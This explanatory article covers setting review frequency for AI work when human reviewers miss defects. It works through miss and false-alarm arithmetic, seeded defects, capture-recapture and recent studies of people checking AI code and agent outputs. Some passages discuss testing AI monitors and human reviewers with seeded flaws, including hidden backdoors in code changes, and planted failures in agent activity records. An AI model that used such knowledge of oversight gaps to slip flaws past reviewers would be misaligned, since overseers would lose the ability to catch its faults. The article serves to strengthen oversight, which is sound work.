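# Setting Review Frequency for AI Work When Human Reviewers Miss Defects

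## What reviewer error does to the numbers

Inspection means checking work against a standard, then accepting it or sending it back. It developed alongside mass production in factories, and people now do much the same when they review an AI system's code or reports before anyone relies on them. How much to review depends on the volume of work, how much of it is faulty, what a reviewer's time costs and how much harm a fault does. It also depends on how many faults the reviewer will miss, which review plans often leave out.

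Leaving out the reviewers' miss rate amounts to setting it at zero. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes this habit among engineers who design a product and then write its inspection procedure, mistakenly assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate. Error rates can be as low as one in a thousand on very simple accept-or-reject tasks, but the paper gives 20% to 30% as typical of the more complex tasks that make up most inspection. It also cites detection rates of around 50% for one common method of finding surface flaws, in which a liquid seeps into the cracks and makes them visible. These figures concern physical objects, and people who review AI work have their own miss rates, but zero is a poor guess in either case.

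### Two errors and four outcomes

A defect here is a fault in a piece of AI work that would have made its owner send the work back, had they noticed it. A reviewer can miss a defective item by passing it, or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound one. The miss rate, β, is the share of defective items that the reviewer passes, and the catch rate is 1 − β. The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Most of the surprising results below arise because these two rates have different denominators.

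Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, sets out inspection outcomes in a two-by-two table and matches the two sets of terms. He also warns that β, the statisticians' symbol for the probability of a type II error, has a different meaning in signal detection theory, the psychologists' account of how people tell a faint signal from noise. There, it measures how readily the observer reports a signal.

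An invented team can put sizes on these terms. Its AI system writes 1,000 code changes a week, and 4% of them are defective, so the defect rate p (the share of items that are defective before review) is 0.04. The reviewer misses 60% of defects and flags 5% of sound changes. A review takes 15 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 30, and each defect caught saves 600 minutes of later trouble. All of these figures are illustrative; nobody measured them. Reading every change would take 250 hours a week, so "the reviewer" has to stand for several people who share the same error rates. On average, a week of full review then comes out like this:

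| | Reviewer passes it | Reviewer flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change is sound | 912 (correct pass, 1 − α) | 48 (false alarm, α) | 960 |
| Change is defective | 24 (miss, β) | 16 (catch, 1 − β) | 40 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The reviewer judges 928 of 1,000 changes correctly, an accuracy of 92.8%, but someone who approved every change unread would be right on 960. Overall accuracy is close to useless when defects are rare, because it mostly reflects how the reviewer handles sound items. The catch rate alone is not much better, because a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything.

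Factories have met the same difficulty. Embrey notes that industry usually measures inspectors by the percentage of defects they detect, and cites work from 1967 in which the ranking of inspectors changed drastically with the measure chosen. He also describes a study by Sheehan and Drury of people inspecting steel hooks. As a group, the inspectors flagged few good hooks and let a relatively large number of bad ones through, although missed defects were the more expensive mistake in that plant. One inspector's results looked quite different because she was rejecting many acceptable hooks over a surface blemish she should have ignored. A single score would not have shown that she needed a clearer standard while her colleagues needed to be more willing to reject hooks.

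### Why the share of flagged items misleads

Most teams never see the table above. They see its bottom row, the number of items flagged and the number passed. The share of reviewed items that the reviewer flags, rightly or wrongly, is the apparent defect rate, and it has two sources. Defective items make up a fraction p of the work and the reviewer flags 1 − β of them, which contributes p(1 − β). Sound items make up the remaining 1 − p and the reviewer flags α of those, which contributes (1 − p)α. Added together:

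apparent defect rate = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

*Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) gives the same expression for the apparent fraction of defective items in a lot. For the illustrative team, it comes to 0.016 + 0.048 = 0.064, so the review log shows a defect rate of 6.4% when the true rate is 4%. Of every 1,000 changes, reviewers flag 64, but only 16 of those are defective, and another 24 defects are among the 936 changes that pass. A manager reading the log might conclude that review is catching everything and that the AI system is worse than people thought.

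The apparent rate can also be exactly right by accident. If the false-alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 5%, the reviewer would flag 24 sound changes and 16 defective ones. The total of 40 would equal the true number of defects, but 60% of the defects would still go into use.

Another problem is that the flag rate changes little when the defect rate changes. The formula can be rearranged as α + p(1 − α − β), which is 0.05 + 0.35p with the illustrative numbers. The flag rate is therefore 5% when there are no defects, and it rises by only about a third of a percentage point for each percentage point of real defects. If the AI system gets worse and the defect rate doubles to 8%, the expected number of flags per week rises from 64 to 78. Chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of about 8 (treating the changes as independent), so the 14 extra flags would be hard to distinguish from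 chance variation in a single week.

It is even harder to spot when a reviewer gets worse, because the work appears to be improving. If the miss rate rose from 60% to 80%, flags would fall from 64 to 56. Similarly, in the sampling plans that Khan and Duffuaa modelled, misses reduced the total inspection the plan called for while increasing the share of defective items leaving inspection. They warn that consumers may think quality is acceptable when it is not.

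Anyone who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards and recover the true defect rate:

p = (apparent defect rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the team this gives 0.014 / 0.35, or 4%, which is the true rate. But the result depends heavily on β. A manager who believed that the reviewer missed only 20% of defects would divide by 0.75 instead and get 1.9%, less than half the true rate. When the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, the denominator is zero. The reviewer then flags good and bad work equally often, so the flags carry no information about quality.

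### The floor under full review

So far the reviewer has read everything. Coverage, written f, is the share of items that someone reviews at all. An escaped defect is one that goes into use, either because the reviewer missed it or because nobody looked at its item. Unreviewed items contribute p(1 − f) escaped defects per item produced, and reviewed items contribute pfβ. The sum simplifies to

escaped share = p[1 − f(1 − β)]

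which is a share of all the work, good and bad. Coverage and catch rate enter this formula only as a product. Reading half the changes with a reviewer who catches 40% of defects removes 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the defects, and the same reviewer reading everything removes 40%. The table below gives the illustrative team's escaped defects per week, out of 40, at several combinations.

| Coverage | Catch rate 40% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 100% |
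|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25% | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| 50% | 32 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| 100% | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Only the right-hand column reaches zero. Everywhere else, the escaped share is still pβ when f is 1, and more coverage can't reduce it because every change is already reviewed. For the team, that floor is 2.4% of all changes, or 24 defects a week. Going from half to full coverage takes another 125 hours of reviewing and reduces escapes from 32 to 24. With a miss rate of 90%, full coverage would remove 4 defects out of 40. A policy that a human reviews every change therefore sets f, but we can infer very little about safety from it without knowing β.

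Before review, a randomly chosen change has a 4% chance of being defective. After the reviewer approves it, the chance falls to 24 in 936, or about 2.6%. Khan and Duffuaa call this ratio average outgoing quality, the number of defective items that leave inspection divided by the number accepted. This reviewer's approval is evidence that a change is sound, but weaker evidence than most people would assume.

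For simplicity, the formula assumes that the owner repairs every rightly flagged change without introducing a new fault. Duffuaa and Khan (2005), in *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures*, similarly assume that inspection at the rework station is free of error, and they concede that this is limiting where people do that inspection by hand. The formula also assumes that the reviewed items are no more likely to be defective than the rest. A team that can guess which items are defective will do better. If the half it chose to read held 32 of the 40 defects, about 27 would escape instead of 32, though the floor at full coverage would not change.

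The assumption most likely to fail is that β is constant. Duffuaa and Khan observe that researchers usually treat error rates as fixed, although they change with the time allowed, the working environment and the inspector's fatigue. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* makes the same point and adds that errors vary systematically with the quality of the incoming work and the complexity of the item. If a reviewer reads each change less well when reading twice as many, β rises with f, and the bottom row of the table is too optimistic.

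### Where the models come from

Research on inspectors began before the mathematical study of their errors. See and colleagues trace work on visual inspection back to the early 20th century, and by the 1950s engineering and ergonomics journals were publishing studies of inspectors' accuracy. Psychologists were studying a related problem. Embrey recounts that Mackworth, in work published in 1950, reproduced in the laboratory some of the decline in performance over long watches that observers had first noticed in wartime radar operators. Little of this research entered the theory of sampling inspection, which is used to decide how many items a factory should examine before accepting a whole lot. *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error*, a thesis on such plans, describes their classical formulations as treating the human inspector as always perfect. According to *Statistically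 and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a Virginia dissertation, that assumption makes the computations easier but ignores considerable evidence to the contrary.

Methods to correct for inspector error came mostly in the 1970s. According to Duffuaa and Khan's history, Ayoub and colleagues published formulas in 1970 for the outgoing quality and total inspection load of a sampling plan whose inspector makes errors. In 1973, Collins, Case and Bennett worked out how these errors affect the probability of accepting a lot, both with and without replacement of the defective items. Dorris and Foote published a survey of this literature in 1978. In 1983, Raouf and colleagues asked how many times a factory should repeat an imperfect inspection, which matters for parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Maintenance engineers face a similar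 problem, because a machine keeps running and wearing between inspections, and a crack that one inspection misses keeps growing until the next.

### Three decisions that go by one name

A team that decides to "review more" may mean any of three things, and the arithmetic differs for each. The first is reviewing a larger share of finished items, which is a decision about coverage. A finished item has no effect while it waits in the queue, so the team has to decide which items are worth a reviewer's time. The floor pβ limits what the extra review can achieve.

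Reviewing more often may mean checking more often on work that is still in progress. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps with little supervision, can make an error in the morning and build on it all afternoon. The check interval T, the time between two checks, has to be set to suit the damage window D, the time between an error and the moment when its harm can no longer be undone. A reviewer who misses an error at one check may catch it at the next, but this helps only if the next check comes before the damage window closes.

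The team may instead mean to look harder at each item, by spending more minutes on it or adding a second reader. This changes β directly, and for finished work it is the way to lower the floor without improving the AI system. It can also change α. Embrey describes Drury's comparison of inspection studies on coins, glass bottles, food products and sheet glass, in which inspectors who had more time per item rejected more of the faulty items and more of the good ones. Looking harder also leaves fewer hours for reviewing other items. If the illustrative reviewer could catch 80% of defects by spending 30 minutes on a change instead of 15, 250 hours would be enough to read half the changes carefully or all of them quickly, and 24 defects a week would escape either way.

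## Measuring how many defects a reviewer misses

The illustrative team's 60% miss rate is an assumption. A real team has to measure its own, and the review log isn't enough to do that. If the log shows 16 confirmed defects in a week, reviewers might have caught 40% of 40 defects or 80% of 20. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that counts from a single imperfect inspector can't separate the defect rate from the catch rate, however much data the team collects. Asking the reviewers isn't much help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new interface for checking an AI agent's work made people more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

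The team therefore needs another way to learn which items were defective. It can plant known defects, have a stronger checker re-read a sample, compare the findings of two independent reviewers, or wait for missed defects to cause trouble. These methods are listed roughly from most to least reliable, because the team knows less about the right answers with each one.

### Planting known defects

Seeded defects are known defects that someone puts into the review stream to measure how many the reviewer catches. With code, the person running the test might take a sound change, break it, get a colleague to confirm that the owner would send it back, and submit it like any other change. The miss rate is the share of seeded defects that the reviewer passes. Someone has to remove the missed ones before release.

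The usual formula for estimating a proportion gives the number of seeds. To know the miss rate β to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the team needs

n = 1.96² × β(1 − β) / d²

With β at 0.6 and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 92. The reviewers would miss about 55 of those seeds, and the interval would run from 50% to 70%. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many seeds, about 369. Both sample sizes give only one average for the whole team. A separate figure for each of ten reviewers, at the 10-point margin, would take about 920 seeds. Splitting 92 seeds evenly over four kinds of defect leaves 23 of each, with a margin of about 20 points per kind.

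Reviewing 92 seeds at 15 minutes each takes 23 hours. If the illustrative team planted them all in one week, 132 of that week's 1,092 changes would be defective, three times the usual share. Spreading the seeds over ten weeks would raise the share only from 4% to just under 5%.

Seeded defects measure misses but not the false-alarm rate, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) notes about its own planted errors in scientific papers. Mixing in items that are probably sound allows false alarms to be measured too. In each of two fields, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 45 copies of papers with injected errors and 15 clean copies, then checked whether the complaints about the clean copies were false alarms. The reviewers were AI systems, but the design would work equally well for people.

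The team also has to decide what counts as a catch. A reviewer who sends back a seeded change because of its variable names hasn't found the fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had three language models vote on whether each review had identified each injected error, and about a third of the injections still had to be checked again against the full paper. The definition can change the miss rate a lot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts verified an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts gave low agreement scores to 44% of the planted errors, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, against 17% where the AI output was correct. The miss rate is 56% if doubting the output counts as a catch, and 79% if the expert has to act on the doubt. The second definition is the right one for a review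 that decides whether work goes into use, because the defect still escapes if the reviewer doubts the item but doesn't stop it.

### Whether seeds resemble real defects

The sample-size formula accounts for chance, but not for seeds that are easier to find than real defects. Suppose that 20 of the illustrative team's 40 weekly defects are easy and its reviewers catch 60% of them, while the other 20 are hard and they catch 20%. The overall miss rate is still 60%. If every seed is easy, the team will measure a miss rate of 40%, and planting more easy seeds will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 60%.

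Seeded defects probably tend to be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* listed 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology papers, then planted 100 errors, ten to a paper. They were too basic, and AI models found them so easily that the benchmark could no longer distinguish good reviewing from bad. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The equivalent in AI-written code might be a missing permission check, which a reviewer can find only by noticing that something isn't there.

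A second person can confirm that a seed is a real defect. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw two versions of a machine-learning experiment side by side, the original and one with an injected flaw, and chose the sounder design. They then learned what the flaw was and rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid. This process removes seeds that a sensible owner would have accepted. It is a weaker test of how hard a flaw is to find, because comparing the two versions gives reviewers a large hint about where to look.

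The team's own history is a better source of realistic seeds. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for an Australian government department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest replaying near misses as well as constructing failures. A set made up only of past defects that reviewers missed will be too hard, so it should also include defects they caught.

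### Whether seeding changes the reviewer

People report a target less readily when targets are rare, so adding defects to the stream can change the behaviour that the team is trying to measure. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this in a field experiment with 290 users of a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The users looked for blast cells, a cancerous type of white blood cell. A third of the images had known answers, and users received immediate feedback on these and won prizes based on them. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed blasts, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

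Feedback and prizes probably made that effect larger than silent seeding would. But a heavily seeded queue may still make reviewers more vigilant, producing a lower miss rate than the team has in an ordinary week. That lower rate would hold only while the seeding continued. AI reviewers can also be sensitive to the defect rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for wrong financial figures in drafts after learning the true error rate. It checked more as the rate rose, and at 2% it checked nothing in three cases out of four. The paper cautions that this is not direct evidence about people. With either kind of reviewer, the slow ten-week schedule is safer than planting all the defects at once, and the reviewers should not know which weeks contain seeds.

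### Test images at airports

Airport security has routinely used seeding, in the form of threat image projection, which shows screeners fictional weapons or explosives on their X-ray screens while they inspect real baggage. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for it. In the UK version as of January 2023, the system may either project a threat into the image of a real bag or show a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside. It must not alert the screener beforehand. Afterwards, a message tells the screener that they caught the test image, missed it, or responded when there was none. The authority has to check that the images are realistic and up to date, and a screener should not see the same whole-bag image again within 12 months. The system must also store each screener's results for at least a year.

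The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit of the American version, reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the test images to measure screeners, keep them attentive and maintain their skill at spotting things they rarely see. Airport security directors must review the scores every month, and screeners who fall below a target take remedial training. TSA staff also adjust the image library. They may replace an image that nearly everyone catches with a harder one, and they reassess images that screeners often miss, in case those are unrealistically difficult. These adjustments keep the test useful, but they can also change the average score when screeners' ability has stayed the same. A team that wants to track its miss rate over time should keep a core set of seeds at the same difficulty.

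Airport screening shows that continuous seeding of live work is practical at a large scale. There is no public evidence on how accurate the resulting miss rates are, because GAO withheld the scores. GAO also judged the data too incomplete to describe national trends, with nearly 14% of airports reporting no results at all in fiscal year 2013. TSA also had trouble with occasional undercover tests, in which role players try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. In 2015, it concluded that earlier results from one such programme were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than screeners' true performance. It hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check. An X-ray test also takes less effort than most tests of AI work, because one stored image can be used for many screeners, while a good seeded code change takes time to write and 15 minutes to review.

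### Proposals for AI approval queues

There are now proposals to do the same with people who approve AI agents' actions. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing known-bad outputs in with those awaiting approval and tracking the share that reviewers detect, along with measures such as approvals per hour and the age of the queue. If reviewers can't handle the load, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

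*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. Besides airports, it cites clinical laboratories, which US rules require to process samples whose results are known but withheld from them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, has planted failures in records of agents' activity to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the paper, nobody had run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors by November 2026. It adds that seeding tests plausibly overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

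The proposed figure combines two stages, so it doesn't show a developer which one missed the flaws. 64% of seeded flaws get through whether the monitors send 90% of them to a person who catches 40% of those, or send 40% to a person who catches 90%. To measure the human miss rate, a developer has to put seeds directly in the reviewers' queue, which can be small. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, so 92 seeds would fill the queue for nearly two weeks. The same paper suggests seeding flawed proposals for major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to approve a large training run. Such decisions are presumably too rare to yield a precise miss rate, though a single approval of a badly flawed proposal would still be worth knowing about.

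### Re-reading a sample

A stronger checker can re-read real work, so the defects aren't artificial. The checker might be a senior engineer who spends an hour on each change instead of 15 minutes, and should not know the first reviewer's verdict. Reid and colleagues describe a version for past cases, in which evaluators with enough time and resources establish the right answer, then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

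Most of the effort has to go into items the reviewer passed, because the misses are among them. In the illustrative week, 936 changes pass and 24 of them are defective. Re-reading 200 of those 936 at random would find about 5 defects, which scales up to an estimate of 24. But chance could put that estimate anywhere from about 6 to 42. With the 16 confirmed catches, that range implies a miss rate between 27% and 72%. The re-reading would take 200 hours of a senior engineer's time. Seeding gave a much narrower range and took 23 hours of review, plus the time to write the seeds.

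The checker will make mistakes too, and they don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose the checker re-reads everything and finds all 16 defects that the reviewer caught but only 16 of the 24 that the reviewer missed. The team would then calculate a miss rate of 50% instead of 60%. False alarms raise the estimate. If the checker found every defect but also wrongly flagged 1% of the 912 sound changes that had passed, that would add about 9 false misses and raise the estimate to 67%. A third person should confirm each supposed miss before it counts.

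Because re-reading takes so much time, it is probably most useful as an occasional check on the seeded defects. If reviewers miss 40% of the seeds but repeated re-reading suggests that they miss 60% of real defects, the seeds are too easy to find.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two ordinary reviewers can also provide an estimate without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecologists who estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. Two reviewers read the same items independently, and the team counts the confirmed defects that each finds and the number that both find. The estimated total is

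defects ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Suppose the illustrative team's first reviewer finds 16 defects in a week's changes and the second finds 15, with 8 in common. The first reviewer has found 8 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 53%. If 16 defects are 53% of the total, the total is 16 × 15 / 8 = 30. The two reviewers have found 23 different defects between them, so the team would conclude that 7 remain. The changes actually contain 40 defects, so 17 remain.

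If every defect were equally easy to find, reviewers with these counts would share about 6 finds on average, and the formula would give 16 × 15 / 6, or the correct 40. Chance could produce an overlap of 8 in a single week, since the standard deviation is about 1.5, but unequal difficulty produces the same error week after week. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of the 20 easy defects and a 20% chance of catching each of the 20 hard ones, each finds 16 on average, and the expected overlap is 7.2 easy defects plus 0.8 hard ones, or 8. The formula then gives 16 × 16 / 8, or 32, even though the reviewers never spoke to each other. Both tend to find the easy defects, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

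Blind spots, the kinds of defect that a given reviewer misses however often they look, make the underestimate worse. If neither reviewer can recognise a certain kind of defect, counting the defects they find won't reveal it. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on logic, they will find few of the same defects, and the formula will overestimate the total. When reviewers read in the same way, it is best to treat the result as a minimum for the number of defects and the catch rate it implies as a maximum.

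More elaborate models don't assume that all defects are equally hard to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts models by whether they allow reviewers to differ in ability and defects to differ in difficulty. Of the three estimators it names as the most effective in software engineering, two allow defects to differ in difficulty. But these models need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. Four people reading all of the illustrative team's changes would spend a total of 1,000 hours a week, so using four is realistic only for a sample of changes.

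Gadrich and Katriel's method is for teams that cannot tell whether two reviewers have found the same defect. It uses only the number of defects each reviewer finds in each item, and estimates the overlap from how strongly the two counts rise and fall together across items. It suits items with several defects each, such as long documents. In their simulations, with an average of 10 defects per item and catch rates of 40% and 70%, estimates of that average had a standard deviation of about 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. The method still assumes that reviewers find defects independently, so defects that are hard for both to find remain a problem.

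### Waiting for defects to surface

The easiest procedure is to count the missed defects that later come to light through failed tests, complaints or incidents, but many never do. If 8 of the illustrative team's 24 weekly escapes surface within three months, the team will count 16 catches and 8 misses and calculate a miss rate of 33%. The true rate can hardly be lower, but it could be far higher. Recent work will also look better than older work because its defects have had less time to appear. The defects that surface are the ones that cause visible trouble, so a hidden backdoor may never enter the count. These records are more useful as a source of realistic seeds than as a measure of the miss rate.

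### From flags to the true defect rate

The team can now use both error rates to correct its 6.4% flag rate with the formula from earlier: (0.064 − 0.05) / 0.35 = 4%. This estimate is less reliable than it looks. Because three-quarters of the team's flags are false, the formula subtracts most of the flag rate and divides the small remainder by 0.35, which magnifies any error. The table shows how the estimate changes if only the false-alarm rate is slightly wrong.

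| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected defect rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 6.7% |
| 5% (true value) | 4.0% |
| 6% | 1.2% |
| 7% | −1.8% |

Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 sound items, nearly two weeks of the team's output. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, one week's flags would be too noisy to give a reliable defect rate. A week with 50 flags would give a defect rate of zero and a week with 78 would give 8%, though both counts are within two standard deviations of the average. These problems arise because false alarms far outnumber real catches. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.5% and the team assumed 0.4%, the same relative error as assuming 4% instead of 5%, the corrected defect rate would be 4.2%.

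The team can estimate the number of defects more steadily if it records which flags turn out to be right. It can then divide the confirmed catches, excluding seeded defects, by the catch rate, without needing the false-alarm rate. Sixteen catches a week at a catch rate of 40% imply 40 defects. If ten weeks of seeding have placed the miss rate between 50% and 70%, the same 16 catches imply between 32 and 53 defects a week, or a defect rate of 3.2% to 5.3%. The team already spends 30 minutes on each false alarm, so recording the outcome adds almost no work.

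## How many defects people miss when they review AI work

Seeding takes weeks, and a team needs a miss rate before then to plan its reviews. The oldest source is factory inspection, where the typical error rate for complex tasks is 20% to 30%, according to See and colleagues' figures. People who check AI work seem to do worse. In five experiments published in 2025 and 2026, they missed between 46% and 67% of defects on average.

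Inspecting steel hooks or glass bottles is only loosely comparable to reviewing new code. An inspector checks many similar objects for a short list of flaws, whereas a code reviewer first has to work out what the code should do. The five experiments are also small, and they define a catch in different ways. Before using a number from one of them, a team should know what the reviewers were looking at and how many defects they had reason to expect.

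### Code that passes its tests

In the most detailed measurement, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In every task, an AI coding agent wrote one function, such as one that totals a member's charges. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

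Two of each person's six functions were correct. Another two had a blatant defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The last two had silent defects, meaning the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks. Silent defects matter most for a review policy because people commonly review code after automated tests have run.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. The miss rate was therefore 61%, almost the same as the illustrative team's. Chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 49% to 72%, and the range should be somewhat wider because nearly everyone contributed two results. Participants recognised 32 of the defects but failed to fix four of those. If a reviewer only has to recognise a defect and send the work back, the miss rate is 55%.

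The average conceals very large differences between the six tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
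| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed status, not the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |

The defect in the Conflicts task was a single wrong symbol, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". The researchers would have reported a miss rate of around 90% if all six defects had been like that one, and about 25% if all six had been like the refund error. Their pilot sessions had not revealed these differences, which should worry anyone who plans to judge by eye how hard a seeded defect is to find.

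Of the 43 silent defects that participants failed to fix, only 6 got through because someone relied on the required checks alone. In 23 cases, the participant made only general extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 5 cases, they tested for a plausible but different problem. In another 5, they ran a test whose output exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. The remaining 4 were failed repairs.

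The Billing task shows why general checking achieves so little. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the refund error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, the reviewer has to ask what this particular function might get wrong. One participant reported running the test cases and the required check, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

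Professional developers describe the same shortcut of treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports this from interviews with 17 experienced developers who use AI agents at work, 12 of them at one large company. Interviews can't supply a miss rate, but these suggest that low stakes alone don't explain the behaviour in the laboratory.

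Participants who rated their programming skill higher fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the last figure is rough because the advanced group had only seven people. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

### Reminders that an agent can be wrong

Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three, and saw their first-round results before starting the second. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of attempts), but in the second round their tests were better targeted and they interpreted the results correctly more often. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to have gone well, suspected a trap and looked harder.

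The first-round miss rate of 72% is probably the better estimate for a reviewer who hasn't recently been told about defects they missed, and the second-round rate of 49% is probably better for one who has just had feedback. The researchers acknowledge that practice with the interface may account for some of the improvement between rounds.

Failed checks didn't put participants on their guard overall. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a blatant one and 40% of those that came after. The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, it would rarely help reviewers at ordinary defect rates. The illustrative team has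 24 sound changes for every defective one, so a reviewer would usually have time to relax again before the next defect.

### Mistakes that AI systems made themselves

*Looks Fine to Me* used defects that the researchers wrote themselves, which could have been easier or harder to find than real ones. Two other research groups used mistakes that AI systems had made, and their participants missed about half of them.

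In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs, because there is much less to read. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong. The session took 45 to 60 minutes, about five minutes per item.

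The programmers accurately judged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 74% of the correct ones, which gives a miss rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. A coin toss would have caught about as many incorrect assertions but rejected half of the correct ones, so the programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

The false-alarm rate deserves as much attention as the miss rate. If the illustrative team's reviewers had both of these error rates, they would flag about 269 changes a week, and only 20 of those would be defective. At 30 minutes each, the false alarms would take about 125 hours a week. The false-alarm rate in live work might well be lower, because people who expect half of the items to be wrong have good reason to reject more of them.

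Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English, as AI-written code usually does. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, and people judged less accurately with a poor comment than with a good one. An AI system's explanation of its own work may therefore not help the person reviewing it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their redesigned interface raised confidence without improving accuracy. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user a record of its steps.

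In the opening study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. These figures count failures of the person and the agent together, so they aren't miss rates. The study does give something close to a miss rate for six of the aquarium attempts, in which the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three ended up with the right answer.

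The next study measured misses directly by asking participants to judge whether answers the agent had already produced were correct, using one of three summaries of the agent's work. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so participants may have caught more with the checklist because its answers were easier to check. Across all three summaries, participants missed 33 of 69 wrong answers, or 48%, and wrongly rejected 3 of 36 correct ones.

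For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller interface and compared it with the ordinary record of steps. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, and took a little under four minutes per answer. They could use the browser, and many redid the task themselves. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, a miss rate of 46%. The whole gain came from correct answers. People wrongly rejected two of these with the old display and none with the new one. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement even though reviewers caught no more defects.

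When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Like the programmers who reran the supplied example, they did check the work, but what they checked had little to do with the mistake.

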